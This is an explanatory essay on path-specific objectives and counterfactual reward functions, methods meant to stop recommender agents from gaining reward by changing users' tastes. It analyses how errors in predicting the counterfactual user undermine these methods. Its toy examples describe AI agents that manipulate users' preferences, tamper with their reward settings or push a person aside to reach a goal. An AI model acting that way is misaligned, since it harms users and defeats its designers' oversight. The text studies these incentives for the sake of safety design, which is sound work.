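# Errors in predicting the counterfactual human in path-specific and counterfactual-reward objectives

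## Why these objectives need a prediction of the person

A content recommender chooses which posts to show a user, and designers often train it to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by finding posts that suit the user's tastes, or by showing posts that change those tastes so that the user clicks more often or more predictably. Path-specific objectives and counterfactual reward functions are two proposals for removing an agent's incentive to manipulate users in this way. Both score the agent's actions as if the person had stayed as they would have been under a *baseline*, such as no action or a policy that the designers trust. This hypothetical person is called the *counterfactual human*. Nobody observes them, so a *human model*, learned from data or written by hand, has to predict them, and its errors affect the score that the agent maximises.

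The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the danger that recommenders will make users more predictable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes his remark that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward) changes the state of the world to get reward, and that here the state of the world is the user's brain. An emotional user may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats the claim that deployed recommenders do this as a hypothesis. The case for changing the objective needs only the weaker claim that an agent capable of such influence would get more reward by using it.

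### How to tell whether an objective rewards manipulation

The phrase "as they would have been" gets its exact meaning from *structural causal models*, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. In such a model every variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and of a background noise term. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a small recommender as their example. The posts $D$ affect the user's opinions $O$, and posts and opinions together affect the clicks $U$:

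$$O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U).$$

All randomness in the model comes from the noise terms $\varepsilon$, which stand for whatever the model leaves out about this user on this day. To find what would have happened under other posts $d$, we set $D$ to $d$, keep the noise the same, and recompute the rest. We write $O_d$ for the user's resulting opinions. Because the noise is unchanged, the result describes this particular user rather than an average over people.

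These hypotheticals can also nest. $U_{O_d}$ is the clicks the user would make on the posts they actually saw if they held the opinions that the posts $d$ would have produced. For example, if a user reads political posts and $d$ is a set of apolitical posts, $U_{O_d}$ is how often the user would click on the political posts if they held the opinions they would have formed by reading the apolitical ones. No real session contains that combination, but both proposals depend on quantities of this kind.

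A *causal influence diagram* is the graph of such a model with some nodes marked as decisions or utilities. The agent chooses the decisions and tries to maximise the utilities, and the remaining nodes are other features of the world. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The agent's policy is a rule that turns those observations into a decision, and an optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

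With these pieces Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*, an incentive to influence a variable because doing so changes the agent's utility. There is such an incentive on a variable $X$ if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \,\big|\, o\,\big] \neq 0,$$

where $o$ stands for what the agent observes before it decides and $\mathcal{U}$ is its total utility. In the term $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, the agent's real decision reaches everything except $X$, while $X$ responds to $d$ instead. If that substitution changes expected utility, then the agent's influence over $X$ is part of how it earns its score.

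The same paper proves a graphical test for checking a design without computing these expectations. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the click-maximising recommender, a path runs from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to the clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The user's *original* opinions also affect the clicks, and the recommender could get more clicks if it could set them. But no directed path runs from the posts to the original opinions, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them.

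The test can rule out the incentive but cannot establish that it is present. If the path is missing, the incentive is impossible. If the path exists, it follows only that some system with that diagram has the incentive. The proof constructs one in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. In another system with the same diagram, clicks might barely respond to opinions.

Researchers still use the test on newer training methods. *MONA* (2025) applies it to a scheme that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and for approval given at that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, but under this scheme the incentive covers only the current step.

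To remove the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions, a designer has to break the path that runs from posts through opinions to utility. Carey and colleagues concede that little can be done about the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a fact about people, but the designer can choose the arrow from opinions to utility. They propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the actual clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions but is still rewarded for finding good posts.

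Under the redesign, Everitt and colleagues require the model to predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" the opinion change caused by earlier posts. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) makes this substitution explicit in a later version of the diagram. It adds three nodes: inert posts that change nobody's preferences, the opinions the user would have after seeing them, and the "hypothetical clicks" that a user with those opinions would give to the real posts. Carey notes that no one can observe the hypothetical clicks, since real users act on their actual preferences.

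### Holding the person at the baseline

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the recommender's redesign into a general method. They split the state of the world into a robust part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$. State is delicate when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. There may be no ethical ranking of beliefs to put into a reward function, and even if there were, designers might not trust themselves to write it down. Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not solve the problem, because beliefs affect things the reward does count, such as clicks.

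The method also requires the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making a programmer type out the full command that deletes a code repository prevents accidental deletion, but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete it. Their method suits state that is similarly robust to accidental influence but vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. They suggest that political beliefs may qualify, since most people can think for themselves under influences from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove.

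A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. Its definition takes a baseline action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ that fills in the agent's later actions. Up to a constant that is the same for every candidate action, the score of action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon).$$

This is the utility under action $a$, with the delicate state set to the value it would have had under the baseline action $\bar a$. The first pass of the calculation simulates the world under $\bar a$ and records the path of the delicate state. The second pass simulates the world under $a$ with the same noise, but uses the recorded values wherever the delicate state would have had an effect. The utility from the second pass is the score.

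In the diagram, this means deleting every arrow that runs from the agent's actions or the robust state into the delicate state, from the present step onwards. The arrows from the robust state are included because an action could otherwise change a user's tastes by first changing something else. With no path left from the decision to $Z$, the graphical test rules out a control incentive on it. This holds only if the values put in for $Z$ do not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, since that dependence would reopen the path.

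In a toy problem from the same paper, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is held at "on the path", so the short route is worth nothing even if the agent pushes them off it, and the agent takes the long one. If the person is in the river for some other reason, the held value is "in the river" and the agent takes the short route. The agent therefore still responds to where the person is, but has no reason to move them. It also earns less reward than the ordinary agent, as the designers intend.

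The human model in that problem is trivial, because anyone can see where the person is standing and hold that fixed. Tastes and beliefs are harder to model because no one can measure them directly, and they would have kept changing under the baseline too, as the user talked to friends or grew bored with a subject. The designers need to forecast $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ for a person who will actually live through something else. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot in general provide that forecast.

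The *counterfactual reward function* starts from a different worry. Designers often train a reward function on human feedback, and an agent may then score better by interfering with the feedback than by doing the task. Write $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at time $t$. An ordinary agent collects $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and can raise it by altering either argument. Everitt and colleagues, building on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and others, score the agent instead by

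$$R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t),$$

where $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that the person's feedback would have produced had the agent followed a fixed safe policy. The states are the ones that the agent's actions really bring about. Only the standard for judging them comes from the other world.

In one illustration, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward settings directly. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. Suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that, under this policy, the reward function would have come to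 favour diamonds. It therefore gathers diamonds and gains nothing by stepping on the tiles.

Both constructions let the agent's action have its ordinary effects on part of the world, but replace a part that belongs to the person with its value under a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues show that the counterfactual reward function is a special case of their objective, in which the reward function is the delicate state and the safe policy is the baseline. This special case also assumes that the delicate state does not directly affect the rest of the world. Without that assumption, replacing the person's tastes also changes what happens next, since someone with different tastes clicks on different things and leaves at a different moment. A path-specific objective for a recommender therefore often scores an entire session that never took place, and the human model must correctly predict how the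 counterfactual human would behave at every step of it.

### An example in which the prediction is correct

Koen Holtman, who has written on counterfactual planning in AI agents, devised an example in which a recommender offers a user up to five posts, one after another. If the user clicks a post, the next one appears, and if not, the user leaves. The user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5 and a first panda post with probability 0.4, but clicking the panda post changes the user, who then clicks every later panda post.

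Five cat posts get an expected $0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5$ clicks, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get five clicks with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, for an expected 2.0 clicks. No mixture of the two does better, so a recommender that maximises real clicks shows five panda posts.

Now suppose that the baseline is a session without panda posts and that the human model predicts the user under it exactly. The user's taste for pandas does not change, so each panda post gets a click with probability 0.4, however many came before it. The expected total falls to $0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5$, or about 0.66.

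| Posts offered | Expected clicks from the real user | Expected clicks with tastes held at the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The agent shows cats and gives up about one expected click per session. That click is what it would have gained by changing the user, and the objective doesn't reward that gain. If the user had come to love pandas by watching a documentary, the person under the baseline would love them too. Five panda posts would then score 5, and the agent would rightly show them.

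Even with a perfect prediction, the recommender can still influence the user. If it had only panda posts to offer, it would show them, and some users would change as a side effect. On this point, Carey contrasts path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving a variable away from its baseline value. Such a penalty limits side effects, but it also gives the agent a reason to control the user's opinions to keep them from changing, even when the user would have changed for their own reasons.

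### Target error and estimation error

The panda example assumes a well-chosen baseline and an accurate model. These assumptions can fail separately. Let $Z^*$ be the uninfluenced person whom the designers care about, $Z_{\bar a}$ the person under the chosen baseline, and $\hat Z$ the human model's prediction. For a taste that one can express as a number, such as the probability of clicking a panda post, the total error splits in two:

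$$\hat Z - Z^* = \underbrace{(Z_{\bar a} - Z^*)}_{\text{target error}} + \underbrace{(\hat Z - Z_{\bar a})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

*Target error* comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose an older version of the recommender has spent months showing this user pandas and raised the probability of a click from 0.4 to 0.9. If the designers use the user's tastes at the start of today's session as the baseline, a perfect model will predict 0.9. Its estimation error is zero, but its target error is 0.5. More data would not help, because the prediction is already correct for that baseline. Choosing a baseline is also difficult in principle, since everyone's tastes have been shaped by something and the designers must decide which influences to undo.

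*Estimation error* comes from the model. If the user would click with probability 0.4 under the chosen baseline and the model predicts 0.6, the estimation error is 0.2, regardless of whether the baseline was a good choice. The two errors can offset each other. A model fitted to people who have never seen a panda post might predict 0.4 for the user whose baseline value is 0.9. That prediction would fail a test against the baseline but still describe the person the designers had in mind.

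Estimation error has three main sources. The first is biased data. In Holtman's example, a recommender that shows only pandas averages 2.6 offers and 2.0 clicks per session, so its logs contain a click rate of about 77 per cent for panda posts. A model fitted to that overall rate would predict that the unchanged user has a taste that the posts had in fact created. The second source is extrapolation. The objective requires a prediction of how someone would respond to a fifth panda post if the first four had not changed their tastes, and the data in this example include no such person. The third is influence by the agent, whose actions can alter the records or observations the model uses to make its prediction. The agent's decisions can then affect its utility through the model, even though the designers cut the path that runs through the person.

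## How a biased prediction changes what the agent chooses

Under a path-specific objective, the agent uses the human model to score each available action and takes the one with the highest score. An error in the model affects behaviour only if it changes which action scores highest. A model can be badly wrong about a person and still lead to the right choice, but if two actions score almost the same, a small error can make the agent choose the wrong action.

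### How much an error can cost

Let $V(a)$ be the score that action $a$ would get from a perfect prediction of the person under the baseline, and $\hat V(a)$ the score that the agent computes from its human model. Suppose the two never differ by more than $d$. If $a^*$ is the best action by the true scores and $\hat a$ is the one the agent picks, then

$$V(a^*) \;\le\; \hat V(a^*) + d \;\le\; \hat V(\hat a) + d \;\le\; V(\hat a) + 2d.$$

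The middle inequality holds because the agent picked $\hat a$ for its high computed score. The outer two follow from the limit on the error. The chosen action is therefore at most $2d$ worse than the best one. The loss reaches $2d$ only if the model's score is $d$ too high for the chosen action and $d$ too low for the best action.

A sharper version tracks the error on each action. With $e(a) = \hat V(a) - V(a)$, the same reasoning gives

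$$V(a^*) - V(\hat a) \;\le\; e(\hat a) - e(a^*).$$

An error that raises every action's score by the same amount does not change the agent's choice, because the actions keep the same ranking. A biased prediction can make the agent choose a worse action only if it raises that action's score relative to a better one's.

The bound covers only estimation error. If the designers chose a poor baseline, $V$ itself measures the wrong thing, however small $d$ is. Also, $d$ is the largest error over all actions, whereas tests of predictive models usually report the average error.

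*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a prediction has a small average error but a large error at the chosen setting. An analyst must choose a setting $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a maximum at $t_0$, then falls to zero at $t = 1$. The analyst has unlimited data from random settings and fits a straight line through the origin. If $t_0 = 0.99$, the line's root-mean-square error is about 6 per cent of the maximum outcome. But the line is highest at $t = 1$, so the analyst picks that setting, expecting 99.5 per cent of the maximum, and gets nothing. The line's large errors all lie in the last hundredth of the range, which includes the chosen setting.

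### Why the chosen action tends to be overrated

Optimisation favours overrated actions even when the model has no bias at all. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. The argument takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat V(a^*)] \;=\; V(a^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V(\hat a)].$$

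The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average. The best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So on average the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

The size of the effect depends on how close the options are. With three equally good options, the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error, which had led them to print 0.22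 instead of 0.54. The excess also grows with the number of options. It is about two standard deviations for thirty equally good options, according to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and a recommender chooses among far more posts than that.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation. This lowers high estimates, especially noisy ones, and can change the choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. But the analyst has to know roughly how large the errors are, and the calculation won't account for a systematic bias that nobody suspects.

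Another common safeguard is to split the data, so that one model chooses the policy and a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates it. Bastani and colleagues show that this fails when both models share a bias. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one by design, but evaluation with a predictive model still showed employment gains of around 60 per cent. For cases like this they favour inverse propensity weighting, which *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses. This method reweights recorded outcomes to represent those of the new policy, and needs no model of what would have happened otherwise. The designers of a path-specific objective cannot rely on it alone, because their score includes the clicks of a counterfactual person, for whom there are no recorded outcomes to reweight.

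### Click logs that already contain the influence

Noise pushes the agent towards whichever action happens to be overestimated, but a bias in the logs can push it towards the posts that change people. As an invented illustration, suppose an older recommender offered up to five panda posts to each of 100 users like those in Holtman's example. Sixty left at the first post without clicking. The other 40 clicked it, came to love pandas and clicked the remaining four. The logs contain 260 displays and 200 clicks, a click rate of 0.77.

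A human model fitted to these logs predicts 0.77 for a user with unchanged tastes, where the correct figure is 0.40. The agent compares five panda posts with five cat posts, which score 0.97:

| Predicted click rate for pandas | Computed score of five panda posts | What the agent shows | True score of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (correct) | 0.66 | Cats | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 0.93 | Cats | 0.97 |
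| 0.51 | 1.00 | Pandas | 0.66 |
| 0.77 (pooled logs) | 2.44 | Pandas | 0.66 |

The agent's choice changes at 0.5, the click rate for cats. Below 0.5, the error doesn't affect the choice, but above it the agent shows five panda posts, as a recommender that only maximised clicks would. The pooled model gives pandas a score of 2.44, but real users click only 2.00 times on average, even counting the effect of their changed tastes. The score is too high because the model predicts clicks on the first post using a rate that comes mostly from people whose tastes that post had already changed.

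The mistake lowers the objective's score by only 0.31. The model overrates the panda posts by 1.78 clicks, so the bound allows a loss of up to 3.55. But the posts also changed the tastes of 40 in every 100 users. The objective assigns no value to tastes, so a bound on lost score cannot limit the harm from changing them. More logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.77 more precise.

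Designers pool data in this way, for example by sorting users into interest groups, because one user's click history is usually too short to reveal that user's tastes. Holtman objects that pooled data make it very hard to separate users' original opinions from the opinions they hold after seeing the posts.

Carey and colleagues suggested two ways to keep the influence out of the prediction. One is to use a model that assumes each click is independent of earlier posts. Fitting this model to ordinary logs produces the 0.77 model, because it can't represent a change in taste and so includes the effect of that change in its estimated click rate. The other is to learn from only one post per user. This works in the illustration, where 40 of the 100 users click the first panda post, so the model predicts 0.40 and the agent shows cats.

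Holtman accepts the one-post method but warns that it severely limits the training data and may make recommendations much worse. Here it discards 160 of the 260 displays, and with longer sessions it would discard nearly all of them. Having less data makes the estimates noisier, which brings back the optimiser's curse. With 100 users per topic, the estimated click rate has a standard error of about 0.05. If thirty topics like pandas all have a true rate of 0.40, the highest of their estimates will average about 0.50, level with cats, so the agent will often pick one of these topics by luck.

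The first post of a session is also rarely the first post a user has ever seen. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that earlier policies have already biased the users in the data. Using only one post per user therefore removes the influence of the current session but not of earlier ones.

### Users who leave

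Logs can also be misleading when posts don't change anyone, because people who dislike what they see stop producing data. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender whose dissatisfied users may leave and never return. The recommender starts without information about each user's type and can infer it only from the user's responses. Its policy therefore affects how long it can collect data from each user as well as how many clicks it gets.

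Departures alone could have produced the panda logs, without any change in users' tastes. Suppose that 40 of the 100 users have always loved pandas and click every panda post, while the other 60 never click one. The logs would again contain 260 displays and 200 clicks, with the same 60 departures at the first post.

The agent should now show pandas instead. With tastes held at the baseline, the 40 panda lovers click five times each, so five panda posts should score 2.00. The one-post method finds a click rate of 0.40, and a model that applies this rate afresh to every post scores the pandas at 0.66, so the agent wrongly shows cats. Both stories produce the same logs and the same first-post data. To tell them apart, the designers would need to know whether the 40 users would have clicked later panda posts without having clicked the first.

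The error caused by users leaving also builds up between sessions. If the 60 users who dislike pandas leave for good, next month's logs come only from people who click every panda post, and a model refitted to those logs predicts a click rate of 1.0. That rate is right for the users who remain, but wrong for new users and for a baseline under which the 60 would have stayed.

### Inferring tastes from choices

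So far the human model has predicted clicks directly. Many designs instead estimate the tastes behind the clicks, and for this the designers need a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's tastes turn into choices. Carroll and colleagues call such an assumption almost a necessity, because both the tastes and the way they change are hidden. They use a form of the logit model, a standard tool in economics. The probability that a user picks item $x$ is

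$$P(x) \;\propto\; \text{share}(x)\; e^{\beta v(x)},$$

where $\text{share}(x)$ is the fraction of the feed that $x$ takes up, $v(x)$ is its value to the user, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they value most.

Mistakes about either factor distort the inferred tastes. If a feed is 80 per cent pandas and 20 per cent cats, a user who likes both equally will pick pandas 80 per cent of the time. A model that leaves out the share term would infer a strong taste for pandas from data that reflect only what the old recommender showed.

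The consistency parameter, $\beta$, causes a subtler problem. If a user picks pandas 73 per cent of the time from an evenly split feed, then $\beta$ times the difference in value is about 1. The choices fit a difference of 1 with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 0.25 with $\beta = 4$ equally well. In the simulated users of Carroll and colleagues, $\beta$ varies from 1 to 4 depending on a person's preferences. A model with a constant $\beta$ would represent a user who had become more predictable as one who had come to care more. Under that model, a recommender that made its users more predictable would appear from its logs to have served them better.

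A wrong choice model may predict clicks poorly, and Carroll and colleagues found this a useful warning sign in simulation. But this check cannot distinguish between two models that predict clicks equally well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about a user's preferences can produce the same distribution of choices, so it may be impossible to identify the correct one from choices alone.

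### What an inaccurate prediction still protects

Farquhar and colleagues answer part of this worry. They concede that estimates of the person under the baseline will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that even inaccurate estimates remove the instrumental control incentive. The graphical test checks only whether the value used for the delicate state depends on the agent's action, not whether that value is accurate.

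The pooled-log model meets this condition as long as the designers fit it before the session and don't update it afterwards. The predicted rate stays at 0.77 whatever the agent shows, and the agent would get the same score if panda posts had no effect on anyone. The agent therefore has no control incentive on the user's tastes, but it still shows the same five panda posts as the click-maximiser and changes the same 40 of every 100 users.

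The path-specific objective can still protect users when the human model is biased. Suppose the recommender can instead offer cats or an alarming news story. Users click the story with probability 0.3, and those who do are so agitated that they click everything else in the session. A click-maximiser opens with the story because that gives an expected 1.5 clicks, against 0.97 for cats alone. Under the path-specific objective, with correct predictions, opening with the story and continuing with cats scores 0.58, so the agent shows only cats. If the human model is fitted to the click-maximiser's pooled logs, it overestimates clicks on cats, because the extra clicks that the story caused are logged as clicks on cats. The agent still has no reason to show the story.

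So the defence holds when the reward for influencing users comes from clicks on other posts, but it fails for pandas because the posts that change the user also get the extra clicks. Carey and colleagues warned more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Here, the logged click rate for pandas is high because pandas change people, so an agent that follows the click rate behaves much as if it were trying to change them.

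An agent with a fixed but mistaken prediction still stops showing pandas once the designers correct the number, whereas a click-maximiser with a better model of its users gets better at changing them. Correction doesn't help in a case Farquhar and colleagues raise, where the most interesting content for a user, given their present views, also happens to radicalise them. An accurate human model would give that content a high score, and the agent would show it despite having no incentive to radicalise anyone.

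Their argument also depends on the agent being unable to influence the prediction. If the designers retrain the human model on the agent's logs, the panda posts the agent shows this month raise the click rate that the model predicts next month.

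## What experiments cannot reveal about the person under the baseline

Designers who distrust their click logs can run experiments. To find out whether the panda logs came from changed tastes or from users who had always loved pandas, they could show another panda post, on a later day, to the 60 users who ignored the first. About 24 would click if each had a 40 per cent chance of doing so, and none would if all the panda lovers had already clicked the first post. But some questions about the counterfactual human can't be tested this way. A path-specific objective can combine the value one variable takes under the agent's action with the value another would have taken under the baseline. No one experiences both the action and the baseline, so even unlimited randomised trials may fail to determine the score.

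### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose an app can show its usual layout, the baseline, or a new one. Let $W$ be the topic that fills a user's session. Under either layout, half of users get sport and half get politics, at random. Each user comes to prefer the topic they read, so their preference $Z$ equals $W$. The utility is 1 if the topic matches the preference and 0 if it doesn't. Preference is the delicate state, so the new layout's score compares the topic a user gets under the new layout with the preference they would have formed under the usual one.

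Two causal models fit this description. In the *same-topic model*, each user reads about the same topic under either layout. In the *swapped-topic model*, the new layout switches every user's topic, from sport to politics or from politics to sport.

Randomised trials give the same results in both models. Whichever layout users get, half read about sport, half read about politics, and the utility is 1. If the designers pick the topic themselves, the preference follows it and the utility is again 1. Even if they could set a user's preference directly, it would match the topic half the time in either model. Yet the path-specific value of the new layout is 1 in the same-topic model and 0 in the swapped-topic model. In general it equals

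$$P(W_a = W_{\bar a}),$$

the share of users who would get the same topic under the action $a$ and the baseline $\bar a$. Trials reveal how often each topic occurs under each layout, but not how the two outcomes pair up within a person, so every value from 0 to 1 fits the data. If the agent also had a safe option worth 0.5, it should choose the new layout in the same-topic model and the safe option in the swapped-topic model. No trial could tell the designers which choice was right.

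Showing both layouts to the same people would not solve the problem. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe the trial needed, in which each person would go through one condition, everything would return to its earlier state, and the person would then go through the other with nothing carried over. Such trials are rarely possible, and they are even harder to run for a recommender because the changes in taste that worry designers do carry over.

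### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this problem arises. A quantity is *identifiable* from experiments if any two models that share a diagram and agree on the result of every possible experiment also agree on that quantity. The score of the new layout is not identifiable.

Their theorem concerns the arrows that an objective keeps and those it cuts. A variable $W$ that lies between the action and the utility is a *recanting witness* if three conditions hold:

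- a path of kept arrows runs from the action to $W$;
- a path of kept arrows runs from $W$ to the utility;
- another path from $W$ to the utility contains a cut arrow.

Experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if the diagram contains a recanting witness. This is a variable $W$ that takes the value it has under the action along one path and the value it would have had under the baseline along the other, like a witness who changes their story. If the diagram contains no recanting witness, experiments can identify the effect, provided that each noise term affects only one variable.

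The paper's main example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Experiments can't answer this question because pneumonia is a recanting witness, meaning that it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

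In the multi-step diagram of Farquhar and colleagues, the recanting witness is $S_1$, the robust state just after the agent's first action. It affects later rewards through kept arrows, and it also affects the next delicate state, $Z_2$, through an arrow that the objective cuts. In a recommender, $S_1$ might include what the user has just read, which influences both what they do next and what they come to like. A one-step problem has no recanting witness, because the cut arrow leaves the action itself. (Farquhar and colleagues' wording of the theorem contains an extra negation that reverses it, but their conclusion about $S_1$ is correct.)

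Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. Designers could restrict themselves to such cuts, but either choice has a drawback. If they leave the arrow from $S_1$ to $Z_2$ in place, the agent can again gain by using what the user reads to change the user's tastes. If they instead cut the arrow from the action to $S_1$, they remove that incentive, but the agent also gets no reward for any later benefit of its action.

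Linear models are an exception, as Avin and colleagues note. If the utility were a weighted sum of $W$ and $Z$, its expected value would depend only on the average of each, which separate trials can estimate. But a recommender gets clicks when its posts match the user's tastes, so the expected number of clicks depends on how posts and tastes vary together.

### What each way forward assumes

To get a single score in spite of this, designers have to add an assumption that experiments cannot check. Different assumptions give different scores for the new layout:

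| Way forward | Assumption | Score of the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-world independence | A user's topic under one layout carries no information about their topic under the other | 0.5 |
| Noise monotonicity | Users keep their rank order from one layout to the other | 1 |
| Bounds | None beyond what the trials support | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Simulator | Its programmers chose the right causal model | 1 or 0, depending on the model |
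| Learnable, stable mechanisms | The agent can learn how each person's outcome arises, in both worlds | 1 or 0, whichever is true |

*Cross-world independence* is the assumption that certain outcomes under the action are statistically independent of outcomes under the baseline. In a one-step problem, it concerns the clicks that a user would give under the action if their taste had some value $z$. These have to be independent of the taste that the same user would have under the baseline. The expected score is then

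$$\sum_z \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a, z\,]\; P(z \mid \bar a),$$

and ordinary data can supply both factors. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, compare the models that license this step. Pearl's structural causal models with independent noise terms imply the independence. More cautious models, which make assumptions only about outcomes within a single world, do not.

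When there is a recanting witness, the designers must also assume that $W_a$ and $W_{\bar a}$ are independent. Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, derive the resulting formula for several intermediate variables. The assumption is hard to believe of people, because it means that a user's reaction to one feed gives no information about how the same user would react to another, once the designers have accounted for what they know about the user. Lai and colleagues trace failures of cross-world independence to intermediate variables that the model omits, and advise researchers to include more of them. But $S_1$ is already in the diagram, and it remains a recanting witness however well the designers measure it.

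Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, face the same problem in measuring how much of an AI system's effect on a patient passes through the clinician's response to its advice. They assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's values have an order and that, for any fixed values of its causes, a higher noise term never produces a lower value. Each user can then be treated as a fixed point on a line from 0 to 1. Each layout divides the line into one stretch per topic, in the assumed order, with lengths equal to the topics' probabilities. The share of users with a given pair of topics, one under each layout, is the length of the overlap between the two stretches. In the layout example the stretches coincide, so the score is 1, which is correct in the same-topic model and as wrong as possible in the swapped-topic model.

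The score can also depend on the assumed order. Suppose the old layout shows sport to half of users and politics to half, while the new one shows politics to half and music to half. If the order is sport, politics, music, nobody gets the same topic under both layouts and the score is 0. If the order is sport, music, politics, half of users get the same topic under both and the score is 0.5. Topics have no natural order, and the data cannot determine one. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, for any choice of orders, some noise-monotonic model reproduces the observed distribution exactly. In a simulation of six agents moving through a graph, they found that a wrong order could cause large errors. Reversing the correct order caused relatively little error, as one would expect, because a reversal still pairs the same people with the same outcomes.

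A more recent proposal, from Nabi and Benkeser's *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026), replaces the unseen outcome with a *susceptibility marker*, a trait that exists before the agent acts. In one example, a programme chlorinates a community's water, and the marker is a source of contamination upstream. Suppose taps without such a source are never contaminated, and taps with one always are unless the water is chlorinated. The marker then shows which taps would have been contaminated without the programme, and researchers can compare households with the same marker using only outcomes from a single world.

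These conditions imply that the action can push the intermediate variable in only one direction, which rules out the swapped-topic model. If researchers can observe the marker, they can test some of the conditions. But Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that the conditions are plausible in most settings. A recommender's designers would need a trait that reveals, without error, the taste the human model is meant to predict.

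Designers who reject all of these assumptions can calculate bounds. For a one-step problem in which every variable has two values, Robins and Richardson derive limits that hold without cross-world independence. In the form that Andrews and Didelez give, they imply that the expected score $V$ satisfies

$$\sum_z \max\big(0,\; P(z \mid \bar a) + \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, z] - 1\big) \;\le\; V \;\le\; \sum_z \min\big(P(z \mid \bar a),\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, z]\big).$$

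Suppose that half of users would like pandas under the baseline. Under the agent's action, 90 per cent of those who like pandas click, and 20 per cent of the others do. The score is 0.55 if we assume cross-world independence, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. If another action is known to score 0.5, the designers cannot tell which action is better. More data would make the estimates of these bounds more precise but would not bring the bounds closer together.

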